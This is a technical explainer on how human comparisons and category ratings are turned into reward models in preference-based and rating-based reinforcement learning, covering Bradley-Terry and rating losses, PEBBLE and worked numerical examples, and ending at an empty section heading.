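# Rating-based and preference-based reinforcement learning: how discrete human judgements become reward signals

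## What people are asked to provide: comparisons and ratings

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and a programmer usually writes the rule that computes it. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) and rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL) are used when nobody knows how to write that rule. People watch short recordings of the agent and judge them, and a neural network trained on their judgements computes the reward. In PbRL, a person sees two recordings and picks the better one. In RbRL, a person sees one recording and puts it in a category such as "bad" or "good".

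### Learning without a reward function

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the agent has two actions, heater on and heater off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, for instance "on below 70°F, off otherwise". The return is the sum of the rewards over some stretch of behaviour. Many authors discount it by multiplying later rewards by successive powers of a factor γ below 1, so that early rewards count for more. The thermostat's policy is close to random at first, and training shifts it toward a higher expected return.

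A thermostat's reward takes one line to write, but most tasks have rewards that are harder to specify. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a medical study whose designers had to assign a number to a patient's death and chose −60. They also mention football, where a corner is clearly worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much. For a robot that should scramble an egg, the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, observe that a simple approximation of such a function often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. An algorithm can instead infer a reward from demonstrations, but this requires someone who can perform the task. Few people can control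 a machine with many joints and an inhuman body, though they can often recognise when it performs well.

Having a person give every reward directly would take too much of that person's time, because the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore use a reward model, a neural network fitted to human labels that predicts a reward for each state and action. Three processes run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards. The second sends segments of the recorded behaviour to a person to label. The third refits the reward model to all the labels so far and passes the new parameters to the first. With this method, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The labelling has to continue while the policy improves,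 because a policy that trains against a fixed reward model can find and exploit the model's mistakes.

A segment is a sequence of H states and actions, (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), which the person sees as a clip of one or two seconds. The person judges the clip as a whole, whereas the reward model r̂(s, a) works step by step. The link between them is the predicted return of the segment,

r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H),

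with or without discounting. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that gave RbRL its name, used segments of 50 steps. One label therefore bears on a sum of fifty numbers and leaves open which of the fifty steps earned the judgement. The model can sort this out only because similar states and actions turn up in many segments with different labels.

### Two questions about the same clips

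In one task, called Cheetah, White and colleagues asked participants to train a simulated robot to run to the right as fast as it could. Each participant trained the robot twice, once by giving ratings and once by making comparisons.

The comparison question shows two clips and asks which is better. In the version of Christiano and colleagues the person has four possible answers: the left clip, the right clip, equally good, or unable to compare. The program stores the two segments together with a pair of weights. A clear choice puts all the weight on the preferred clip, and a tie gives each clip one half, which during fitting pulls the two predicted returns together. If the person cannot compare the clips, the program throws the pair away. (The fit itself uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring a clip depends on the difference between the two predicted returns.)

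Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish ties from incomparable pairs using a single relation, "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. The person is indifferent, which is a tie, if the relation holds in both directions, and the two are incomparable if it holds in neither. Incomparability arises when a task has several aims, as when one course of treatment does better on one aim and worse on another. A numerical reward cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other. This is a good reason to discard incomparable pairs when training a reward model.

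In the rating format, a person watches one clip and rates how good it is by choosing one of n ordered classes, numbered 0 to n−1. Two classes might be "bad" and "good"; five might be "very bad", "bad", "ok", "good" and "very good". White and colleagues assume that the person can assign a class to any clip, so their format has no option like "unable to compare". A rater who sees the robot cover a lot of ground on its back has to decide how much style matters in order to choose a class.

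Both questions leave it unclear whether the person is judging how well the agent acted or how good its situation is, because a one-second clip gets a single label for both. Clips cut from a long recording generally begin in different states. A robot that starts its clip in mid-fall and recovers has done something difficult, yet it may look worse than one that was already running and kept going. In annotated chess games, as Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, commentators grade moves on six levels, from blunder to excellent, and grade positions separately. An excellent move may be the only one that staves off defeat, and the position after it can still be poor.

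### What each label can express

Suppose that a person judges four pairs of Cheetah clips, and that the rating scale runs from 0 ("very bad") to 3 ("very good").

| Clip A | Clip B | Preference label | Ratings of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls at once | falls a moment later | B is better | 0 and 0 |
| falls at once | runs fast | B is better | 0 and 3 |
| runs fast | runs slightly faster | B is better | 3 and 3 |
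| slides fast on its back | runs slowly upright | none (pair discarded) | whatever classes the rater settles on |

The top three pairs get the same preference label, although the order is all they have in common. White and colleagues imagine a rater objecting, "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" A standard comparison records only that A is better, not how much better it is or that both are bad. An algorithm that learns only from comparisons therefore has no measure of how close the agent is to what the person wants, and White and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck more easily in a mediocre solution.

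Ratings fail on different pairs. In the top and third rows, both clips fall into the same class, so the ratings don't show which is better. White and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using ratings early in training for a coarse picture and comparisons later to refine it. They also argue that "both are good" is more informative than "equally preferable", since the shared class implies the tie. This slightly overstates the case, because two clips rated "good" may differ widely in quality, and often will when there are only two classes.

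Partly by convention, comparisons don't record how much better one option is than another. Lambert describes graded scales that annotators use to compare answers from language models. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale leaves out the tie. Developers commonly reduce these judgements to a plain choice before training on them. Even a graded scale doesn't show absolute quality, because the annotator still marks one answer as preferred when all of them are wrong.

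Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, while a rating on n classes carries at most log₂ n bits, or 2.3 for five classes. A rating reaches this maximum only if all classes occur equally often. Early in training nearly every clip is bad, and if nine clips in ten fall in the lower of two classes, a rating carries less than half a bit on average. Human judgement also limits how much a rating can carry. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) cites George Miller's review of experiments on judgement, which put human capacity for stimuli that vary in one dimension at 1.6 to 3.9 bits, or between three and fifteen distinguishable levels. A scale with dozens of classes would therefore mostly record noise.

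An advantage of ratings is that each one places a clip relative to every other rated clip. Six clips, for example, form fifteen pairs. If two clips fall in each of three classes, six ratings order twelve of the pairs and leave three tied. Ordering all six clips by comparisons, including the tied pairs, takes up to ten well-chosen questions. Some builders of language-model data sets also turn ratings into preference labels by pairing a higher-rated item with a lower-rated one. Plain comparisons, however many are collected, can't establish whether the best clip is any good.

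A rater's standard for "good" may change during a session, although the use of ratings assumes that it stays the same. Daniel and colleagues take it as established that people judge better in relative than in absolute terms, and White and colleagues name fatigue and wandering attention as threats to consistent ratings. A rater may also become stricter as the agent improves. A changing standard affects comparisons less, because the rater judges both clips at the same time and by the same standard.

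### Earlier work on both kinds of label

In the line of work relevant to RbRL, learning from human approval began with feedback on single steps. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced the TAMER framework and tried it on Tetris, among other tasks. While one piece was falling, the trainer could judge where the agent had put the previous one. Knox and Stone told trainers to press "p" for approval or "n" for disapproval, several times for emphasis, or nothing at all. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each state and action and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up predictions over future steps. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects before pressing the key.

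By contrast, a person rating a whole segment does not single out any step, and the agent then maximises a sum of predicted rewards over time. White and colleagues argue that TAMER-style methods, which choose the best-looking action at each moment, may not find the best policy in continuous control. Labelling each step can also be impractical. Knox and Stone found that trainers could not label steps individually when there were several per second, and Cheetah runs through fifty steps in one or two seconds. Christiano and colleagues report that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that the clips are much more useful to the learner.

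Researchers began using preferences over longer behaviour in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) tested their method on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. The abstract of a talk on the method, *Direct Policy Ranking with Robot Data Streams* (2011), describes a cycle close to the modern one: the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against others, the algorithm estimates from the rankings how good policies are, and the robot uses the estimate to build the next policy.

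The demonstrations in that scheme had to be long enough to represent an entire policy. A year later, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, shortened them to snippets, which were ten steps long in most tasks. Both snippets in a pair started from the same state, which removes ambiguity about starting positions but requires a simulator that the experimenter can reset at will. Their expert was a program that compared the snippets with a target policy, so the experiments did not test how well people could make these comparisons. Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips, gave up the shared starting state and used human judges. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had in its later experiments on whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human time.

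Fürnkranz and colleagues supplied the formal framework in the same year as Wilson's paper. Their main example, the six grades for chess moves, uses category ratings. They saw no conflict in this because their framework needed only an order, and a graded position is preferable to any position with a lower grade.

Others used numerical ratings. Daniel and colleagues had an expert score a robot hand's attempts to grasp a box on a scale from −1000 to 1000. They fitted a statistical model to the scores that also estimates its own uncertainty, and the expert gave a new score only where that uncertainty was high. The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials, after 6, 12 and 27 scores. In the third, a thumb joint broke and the robot had to find another grasp. Daniel and colleagues preferred numbers because a ranking conveys one bit and cannot express a strong preference. White and colleagues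 made much the same argument ten years later.

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the scoring to after the fact, so that an expert could grade existing logs, for example those of a spoken dialogue system. They treat the score v of a trajectory as its discounted return plus an error η,

v = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … + η,

and find the rewards by least squares, that is, by making the squared differences between actual and predicted scores as small as possible. One might think of skipping this step and paying out the score as a reward in the last state. They explain why that fails: two very different trajectories, one much longer than the other, can end in the same state with similar scores, so the score belongs to the whole trajectory. Burchfiel and colleagues (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*,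 likewise turned the expert from a demonstrator into a judge.

Learning a reward from ratings of whole behaviours is thus at least ten years older than the name RbRL. White and colleagues changed how the label is interpreted. Least squares on a five-point scale treats the step from "very bad" to "bad" as equal to the step from "good" to "very good". Their loss uses only the probability of each class given the segment's predicted return, and the classes can cover unequal ranges of return.

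## Training a reward model on pairwise preferences

A preference label is a choice between two clips, but the reward model assigns a reward to each step. Christiano and colleagues use a formula that calculates the probability of the choice from these rewards. Most later preference-based methods keep this formula, even when they replace the human rater or the learning algorithm.

### From a choice to a reward

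Let R_A and R_B be the predicted returns of clips A and B, each the sum of r̂(s, a) over the clip's steps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R_A) gives the form on the right, which depends only on the difference between the returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Because the sum has no discounting, the formula implies that the person does not care when in the clip something good happens.

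Training adjusts the network so that the probabilities fit the labels. The cross-entropy loss for one pair is

loss = −μ_A log P(A) − μ_B log P(B),

where μ_A and μ_B are the weights stored with the pair, 1 and 0 if the person chose A. Suppose the rewards in clip A sum to 2.0 and those in clip B to 1.0. Then P(A) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the person chose B, it is 1.313, and the correction to the network is nearly three times as strong. The returns are plain sums, so the loss pushes the reward of every step in a clip equally hard, whichever step decided the choice.

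Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) note in *PEBBLE* that fitting the reward model amounts to binary classification, although the model itself is not a classifier. The input is a pair of clips, the two classes are "A is better" and "B is better", and the log-odds are R_A − R_B, the difference between the clips' total predicted rewards. Statisticians call this logistic regression. After training, the policy uses the predicted reward for each step, r̂, which no rater saw or labelled, and the predicted preferences are no longer needed. If the clips have equal length, adding the same constant to r̂ at every step leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The labels therefore don't fix the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues standardise the model's output before the policy uses it.

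"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes that the person answers at random 10% of the time. If the preferred clip's predicted reward is higher by 1, its probability of being chosen changes from 0.731 to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708, and the loss becomes 0.345. The assumption makes little difference for a close call like this, but a large one when one clip is far better. With a difference of 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip about one chance in 22,000, whereas people make slips at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer is. One slip on such a pair would give a loss of 10, and training would distort the reward to accommodate it. Under the 10% assumption, the worse clip always has a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss cannot exceed 3.0 and the slip has almost no effect on the network.

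A tie gives each side of the pair a weight of one half. The loss is then lowest when the two returns are equal, so a tie in the example would pull the returns of 2.0 and 1.0 together. Christiano and colleagues expected many pairs to be discarded in a pendulum task, where the pendulum could be off the side of the screen.

### Choosing pairs and spreading out the labels

Christiano and colleagues train three reward models, each on its own random sample of the labelled pairs, drawn with replacement. The reward is the average of the models' standardised outputs. To choose which pairs to show people, the program draws ten times as many as it needs, has each model predict the winner of each pair, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Pairs on which the models already agree are expected to add little information. Christiano and colleagues call this selection method a crude approximation,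 and in some of their tasks it did worse than random selection. Lee and colleagues later found that selecting uncertain pairs helped with a four-legged robot but made no difference in two easier tasks.

In the simulated robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell gradually, reaching half its initial value after two million frames. To test whether labelling has to continue, Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering all the labels at the start, so the clips never showed the states the policy reached later. In the video game Pong, the agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part.

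Labels can also be concentrated too heavily on good behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) kept the number of simulated labels fixed in a running task and varied how much the policy trained between rounds of labelling. More training improved the policy, so most of the labelled clips showed good running. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The longer the original policy had trained, the worse the new one performed. They suspect that the labelled clips included too little of the transition from poor to good running for the reward model to guide an untrained policy. The effect did not clearly appear in their much smaller tasks with a limited set of states. In one of those tasks, a single reward model sometimes gave spuriously high rewards in states the original policy rarely visited, and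 averaging five models removed the problem.

Christiano and colleagues used the full procedure, with 700 human comparisons per task, to train agents on eight simulated robotics tasks. These agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. They also taught a one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

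### PEBBLE

In the 2017 procedure, a person labels many uninformative clips. An untrained policy moves at random, so the early clips are hard to judge. The learning algorithms are also on-policy, so they learn only from experience the current policy has just produced. Christiano and colleagues chose them because they cope well with a changing reward, but they need a great deal of experience, and the person must keep labelling while the policy gathers it.

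PEBBLE starts with 10,000 steps of unsupervised pre-training, during which the agent earns an artificial reward for novelty. The reward is based on the distance from its current state to a near neighbour among the states it has already visited. This makes the agent's behaviour more varied, so the first clips a person sees differ in ways worth judging.

The agent then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains repeatedly on past experience stored in a replay buffer. Each update of the reward model makes the stored rewards obsolete, which can destabilise learning. PEBBLE therefore recomputes all the stored rewards after each update. The stored states and actions are still valid, so the agent loses no experience.

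Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three locomotion tasks with a simulated rater. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Their version of the 2017 method, which used the newer on-policy algorithm PPO, received up to 2,100 comparisons and still fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, relabelling the stored experience improved performance greatly, and pre-training improved it further. Pre-training also improved the 2017 method on two of the three tasks. Acting as raters themselves, Lee and colleagues taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, far fewer than the 2017 team's 900, although both teams judged the result by eye.

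### What recent methods keep and change

PEBBLE is still the usual baseline. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares a rating-based method with PEBBLE and two later preference-based methods, and uses PEBBLE's SAC setup.

Several recent methods replace the human rater with a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text and answers in text. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) both do this while keeping SAC, and both use single images instead of clips. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase and relabelling but replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with the Plackett–Luce loss, which extends it to rankings of several images. *SPEAR* keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and has the vision-language model write a rough reward function, based for example on distances between objects.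 It trains the policy on this function until the policy stops improving. On six simulated manipulation tasks, SPEAR succeeded 88.9% of the time and PEBBLE 51.4%, even though PEBBLE's labels came from the true reward. Much of the gain seems to come from better exploration. On a drawer-opening task with a simulated rater, SPEAR's exploration aids raised the success rate from about 25% to 88%.

Other methods change how the agent gathers experience. *UBP2* (2026) learns the reward and a model of the environment together from scratch, and uses uncertainty to guide exploration. Offline methods use a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. They usually fit a reward model to a few labelled pairs and use that model to score the remaining data, but with so few labels it easily overfits. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network without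 labels to turn each state and action into a vector, then searches for a direction along which the preferred clips lie further than the rejected ones. Under the paper's assumptions, this search minimises the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward that is linear in the vector, so it still fits a reward model, although Yang and colleagues describe it as doing without one. The search is logistic regression with a few hundred weights, which are much easier to fit than a deep network.

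Reward models for language models use the same loss. Lambert writes it as −log σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Each answer gets a single score instead of a sum over steps.

### Near-identical pairs and ties

Two clips may be so similar that choosing between them is little better than guessing. Wu and colleagues tested five vision-language models on pairs of frames from recorded demonstrations. When the frames were one to five apart, the models declined to answer 75.9% of the time, and 61.5% of the answers they gave were correct. When the frames were more than 30 apart, the models declined 28.3% of the time, and 99.7% of their answers were correct. The figures for the larger gap cover only two of the four tasks, but the trend also holds within each of those two. The study did not test people, whose error rates may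 differ.

Selecting pairs by uncertainty can make this worse, because the reward model is least certain when the two predicted returns are close. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict whether the rater will answer. They multiply its prediction by the expected information gain and ask about the pairs with high scores. On a drawer-opening task with a simulated rater, random selection led to 14% success, uncertainty alone to 21%, predicted answerability alone to 70%, and the product of the two to 81%.

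Christiano and colleagues found ties common in Atari games, where two clips often both earn nothing, and considered them useful as long as they didn't dominate the data. The Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability, so assigning each tied clip a weight of one half is a workaround. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) counts this as a significant limitation. Katkuri and colleagues store only strict preferences in the pairwise methods they test, and the loss function in Yang and colleagues' paper ignores tied pairs.

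*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses an extended model that gives ties a probability, and considers what happens when raters have no tie option. If they choose at random between equally good answers, the observed proportions move towards one half, so a standard fit underestimates the strength of preferences. How the loss handles recorded ties may matter less. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping them with giving them half weights when training models that predict how an environment changes. With 10,000 simulated labels, the effect was small and inconsistent across three environments.

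### Strength of preference and rankings

The Bradley–Terry model can estimate how strong a preference is from how consistently people choose. If they pick A over B 73 times in 100, the estimated difference in reward is about 1.0. If they pick A 95 times, it is about 2.9. In practice a rater usually sees each pair once, so the model has to pool evidence from similar pairs. A perfectly consistent rater's choices provide no evidence of preference strength. The loss on a correctly ordered pair keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.313 at 1 to 0.007 at 5, so something other than the labels, such as a penalty on large network weights, has to limit the scale of the rewards.

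A more direct way to measure how strongly people prefer one option is to ask them. Adding "about equal" as a third answer raises the maximum information per comparison from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) instead give people a slider that runs from strongly preferring one robot path to strongly preferring the other. They assume that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches either end. Their reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as the robot's speed. If the answers contain no noise, a plain choice between two paths rules out the weights on one side of a plane, while an intermediate slider position rules out all weights except those on a plane.

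In driving simulations, 20 slider answers brought the learned weights closer to the true ones than 20 answers with the three options. With well-chosen questions, the slider scored 0.86 and the three options 0.77 on a measure of alignment where 1 is perfect. Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot had to serve a drink. The reward learned from the slider predicted participants' further slider answers better than the reward learned from the three options. However, participants did not rate the resulting robot behaviour significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder to use. People were also noisier than the simulated users. On the scale from −1 to 1, Wilde and colleagues set the noise to 0.1 in the main simulations and, after pilot trials, to 0.35 for people.

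Developers of language models have tried including the strength of a preference in the loss. Lambert describes how the loss for Meta's Llama 2 subtracts a margin from the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. If raters gave the answers 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, and the reward model would then have to score the chosen answer much more than 3 above the other for the loss to become small. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because it helped less as training scaled up.

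A ranking gives more information per question than a single pairwise comparison. Ordering four items gives up to 4.58 bits and a preference for each of the six pairs, although the rater has to make several comparisons to do it. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three items with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With two items, the model is identical to Bradley–Terry. Alternatively, a ranking can be split into pairs, as OpenAI did for its language model InstructGPT, whose raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Pairs from the same prompt reuse the same answers, and shuffling them into the dataset led to overfitting, so OpenAI kept them in one batch and averaged their losses.

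Katkuri and colleagues compared these options using a vision-language model as the rater. The rater answered four questions per round under each method, so ranking four images at a time used twice as many images as comparing two. The table gives the average success rate over five runs, in per cent.

| Training signal | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two images | 89 | 39 | 38 |
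| Ranking of four, Plackett–Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Ranking of four, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |

No format was best on all three tasks. Katkuri and colleagues found no significant difference between the two ways of using a ranking after correcting for multiple tests, but with five runs per method they could easily have missed a moderate difference. On the door and button tasks, all three formats fell short of the true reward by much more than they differed from each other.

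## Training a reward model on category ratings

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two clips' returns, so it cannot use a rating of a single clip. White and colleagues replace the second clip with class boundaries, which are the returns at which "bad" becomes "ok" and "ok" becomes "good". The reward model is the same kind of network as in PbRL and differs only in its training loss.

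### From six ratings to a loss

Suppose a person has rated six clips on a three-class scale: 0 ("bad"), 1 ("ok") and 2 ("good"). The current reward model gives the clips predicted returns of 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 12. (White and colleagues discount the later steps of a clip.)

The program first applies min–max normalisation to these returns:

x = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

The lowest return is 2 and the highest is 12, so the six values of x are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Doubling every return, or adding the same constant to each, would give the same six values, so the loss cannot determine the reward's zero point or unit.

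The program then sets the class boundaries. The outer edges are always 0 and 1. To place the inner ones, it counts the clips the person put in each class (here three, two and one), sorts the clips by x, and cuts the list so that each class gets its count. The lower boundary is halfway between the third and fourth clips, at 0.35, and the upper one is halfway between the fifth and sixth, at 0.85. White and colleagues chose this rule because raters differ in how often they use each class. A more lenient rater might have put one clip in "bad", two in "ok" and three in "good". The boundaries would then be 0.05 and 0.35, and the clip at 0.4 would be classed as "good" instead of "ok", even though the reward model had not changed.

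The probability of each class follows from its two edges. If class i runs from b_i to b_{i+1}, then

P(i) = exp(−k (x − b_i)(x − b_{i+1})) / (the same expression summed over all n classes),

where k is the noise parameter. If x lies between the two edges, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. For every class that does not contain x, the brackets have the same sign and the exponent is negative. The class that contains x is therefore always the most probable.

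For the clip at 0.4, with k = 30, the exponents are −30 × 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.6 for class 0, −30 × 0.05 × (−0.45) = 0.675 for class 1, and −30 × (−0.45) × (−0.6) = −8.1 for class 2. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum gives class probabilities of 0.22, 0.78 and 0.00.

The last step is to compute the cross-entropy loss, summed over the clips. This works as in PbRL, but uses the probability of the class the rater chose. The next result holds if the ratings are in the same order as the returns.

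| Predicted return | x | Rating | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The total loss is 0.60, mostly from the two clips next to the lower boundary. Suppose the person had swapped those two ratings, calling the clip with return 5 "ok" and the one with return 6 "bad". The counts would still be three, two and one, so the boundaries would not move, but the total loss would rise to 3.15. Training would then raise the first clip's predicted return and lower the second's until their order reversed.

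Because the boundaries follow the counts, the model assigns the correct number of clips to each class from the start, even with random rewards. It still has to learn which clips belong in each class. As long as no two returns are equal, the most probable class matches the rating for every clip exactly when every "bad" clip has a lower return than every "ok" clip, and so on up the scale. The reward model can therefore satisfy the classification loss only by putting the clips in the right order.

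### The noise parameter

White and colleagues describe k as a setting for how noisy the labels are, high for a consistent rater and low for an erratic one. With k = 1, the clip at 0.4 gets nearly equal probabilities of 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28. The total loss for the six clips is then 5.43, even though every rating agrees with the order of the returns. Giving each class a probability of one third would give a loss of 6.59.

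More training can't do much about this. In PbRL, the network's predictions can become more confident as it moves the two returns further apart, but here x must stay between 0 and 1, so k limits the model's confidence. With two classes, a boundary at 0.5 and k = 1, the model gives even the best clip in the data set only a 62% chance of a "good" rating.

Implementations therefore have to choose k carefully. White and colleagues use k = 30 in their illustration of the formula, and Wu, White and colleagues (2025) use the same value in their experiments in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, print the formula without k, which is equivalent to setting k = 1.

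The effect of k also depends on the number of classes. Suppose the boundaries are evenly spaced, k is 30, and a clip lies in the middle of a central class. The formula gives that class a probability of 0.93 on a three-class scale, 0.62 on a five-class scale and 0.39 on an eight-class scale. To keep the probability roughly constant, k would have to grow with the square of the number of classes, from 30 for three classes to about 213 for eight. The multi-task paper keeps k at 30 for scales of two to six classes, which implicitly assumes that raters become much less consistent as the scale gets finer. They probably do become less consistent, but the size of the assumed drop comes from the formula, not from data on raters.

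### One hidden score

Consider two adjacent classes, the lower one running from a to b and the upper one from b to c. Dividing the upper class's probability by the lower one's removes the shared denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

k(x − a)(x − b) − k(x − b)(x − c) = k(c − a)(x − b).

The log-odds of the two classes are thus linear in x and zero at their shared boundary. In the example, the log-odds of "ok" against "bad" have a slope of 30 × 0.85 = 25.5. The clip at 0.4 is 0.05 above the boundary, so its log-odds are 1.275 and its odds are 3.6 to 1, which matches the probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22.

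With two classes, the outer boundaries a and c are 0 and 1, and the probability of "good" is 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − b))), where x is the clip's predicted return, b is the boundary between the classes, and k sets how sharply the probability changes around b. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the boundary in place of the second clip's return. In effect, the model compares each clip with an imaginary one whose return is halfway between those of the worst "good" clip and the best "bad" one.

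With more classes, the formula belongs to a known family of statistical models. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) describes two relevant members. An adjacent-category logit model specifies the log-odds of each pair of neighbouring classes, with the same slope for every pair in its common form. A stereotype model gives each class a score, and the log-odds of any two classes change in proportion to the difference between their scores. With fixed boundaries, the RbRL formula is a stereotype model whose scores are the midpoints of the classes. The usual stereotype model also has a free constant for each class, but in RbRL the boundaries determine these constants. If the boundaries are evenly spaced, all the slopes are equal, so the formula becomes the common adjacent-category model.

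When the boundaries are uneven, the slopes differ. In the example, the slope is 25.5 at the lower boundary and 19.5 at the upper one. The model therefore implies that the person tells "bad" from "ok" more consistently than "ok" from "good". This difference arises only because the first two classes together cover a wider range of returns, and nothing in the ratings supports it.

### Where each class is most probable

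White and colleagues state that each class is most probable when the return is at the midpoint of the class, and that its probability falls steadily on either side. This is wrong for the lowest and highest classes. The numerator of the formula does peak at the midpoint, but the denominator changes with x too. Taking both into account, the logarithm of P(i) changes with x at the rate

2k(m_i − M),

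where m_i is the midpoint of class i and M is the average of all the midpoints, weighted by the probabilities of their classes. The lowest class has the lowest midpoint, so m_i is always below M and the probability falls all the way from x = 0. By the same reasoning, the probability of the highest class rises all the way to x = 1.

White and colleagues' example, with five evenly spaced classes and k = 30, shows the difference. The probability of the lowest class is 0.76 at its midpoint of 0.1 and 0.92 at 0. This makes sense because the worst clip in the data set should be the most likely to be rated "very bad".

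A class between the lowest and highest is most probable exactly at its midpoint only when the classes on either side of it are arranged symmetrically. In the six-clip example, the midpoint of "ok" is 0.6, but the class is most probable at 0.57. This shift hardly matters because the probability is about 0.99 at both points. With k = 1, the peak moves to 0.75.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* repeats the midpoint claim and bases a proof on it. The paper argues that the loss is lowest when every clip's return equals the midpoint or a boundary of its class, so the person's true reward function, which may spread clips differently, need not minimise the loss. The paper's derivative of the loss contains terms in the return itself, but these cancel because the differences between the label and the predicted probabilities sum to zero over the classes. This leaves the expression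 above with its sign reversed. The best positions for the lowest and highest classes are therefore the outer edges of the scale, 0 and 1. An inner boundary is generally a poor position because the two classes that meet there are equally probable.

Even after the correction, the paper is right that the original RbRL loss tends to erase differences within a class. In the lowest and highest classes, however, the loss pulls clips towards the ends of the scale. Suppose that two "bad" clips have true normalised returns of 0 and 0.3, and two "good" clips have 0.7 and 1. A reward model that predicts 0 for both "bad" clips and 1 for both "good" clips gets a lower loss than the true reward. The strength of this pull depends on the width of the class. In the six-clip example, moving a "bad" clip from its class midpoint to 0 lowers the loss by only about 0.01. On the evenly spaced five-class scale, the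 same move lowers it by 0.18.

### Ordered logit and the ordinary classifier

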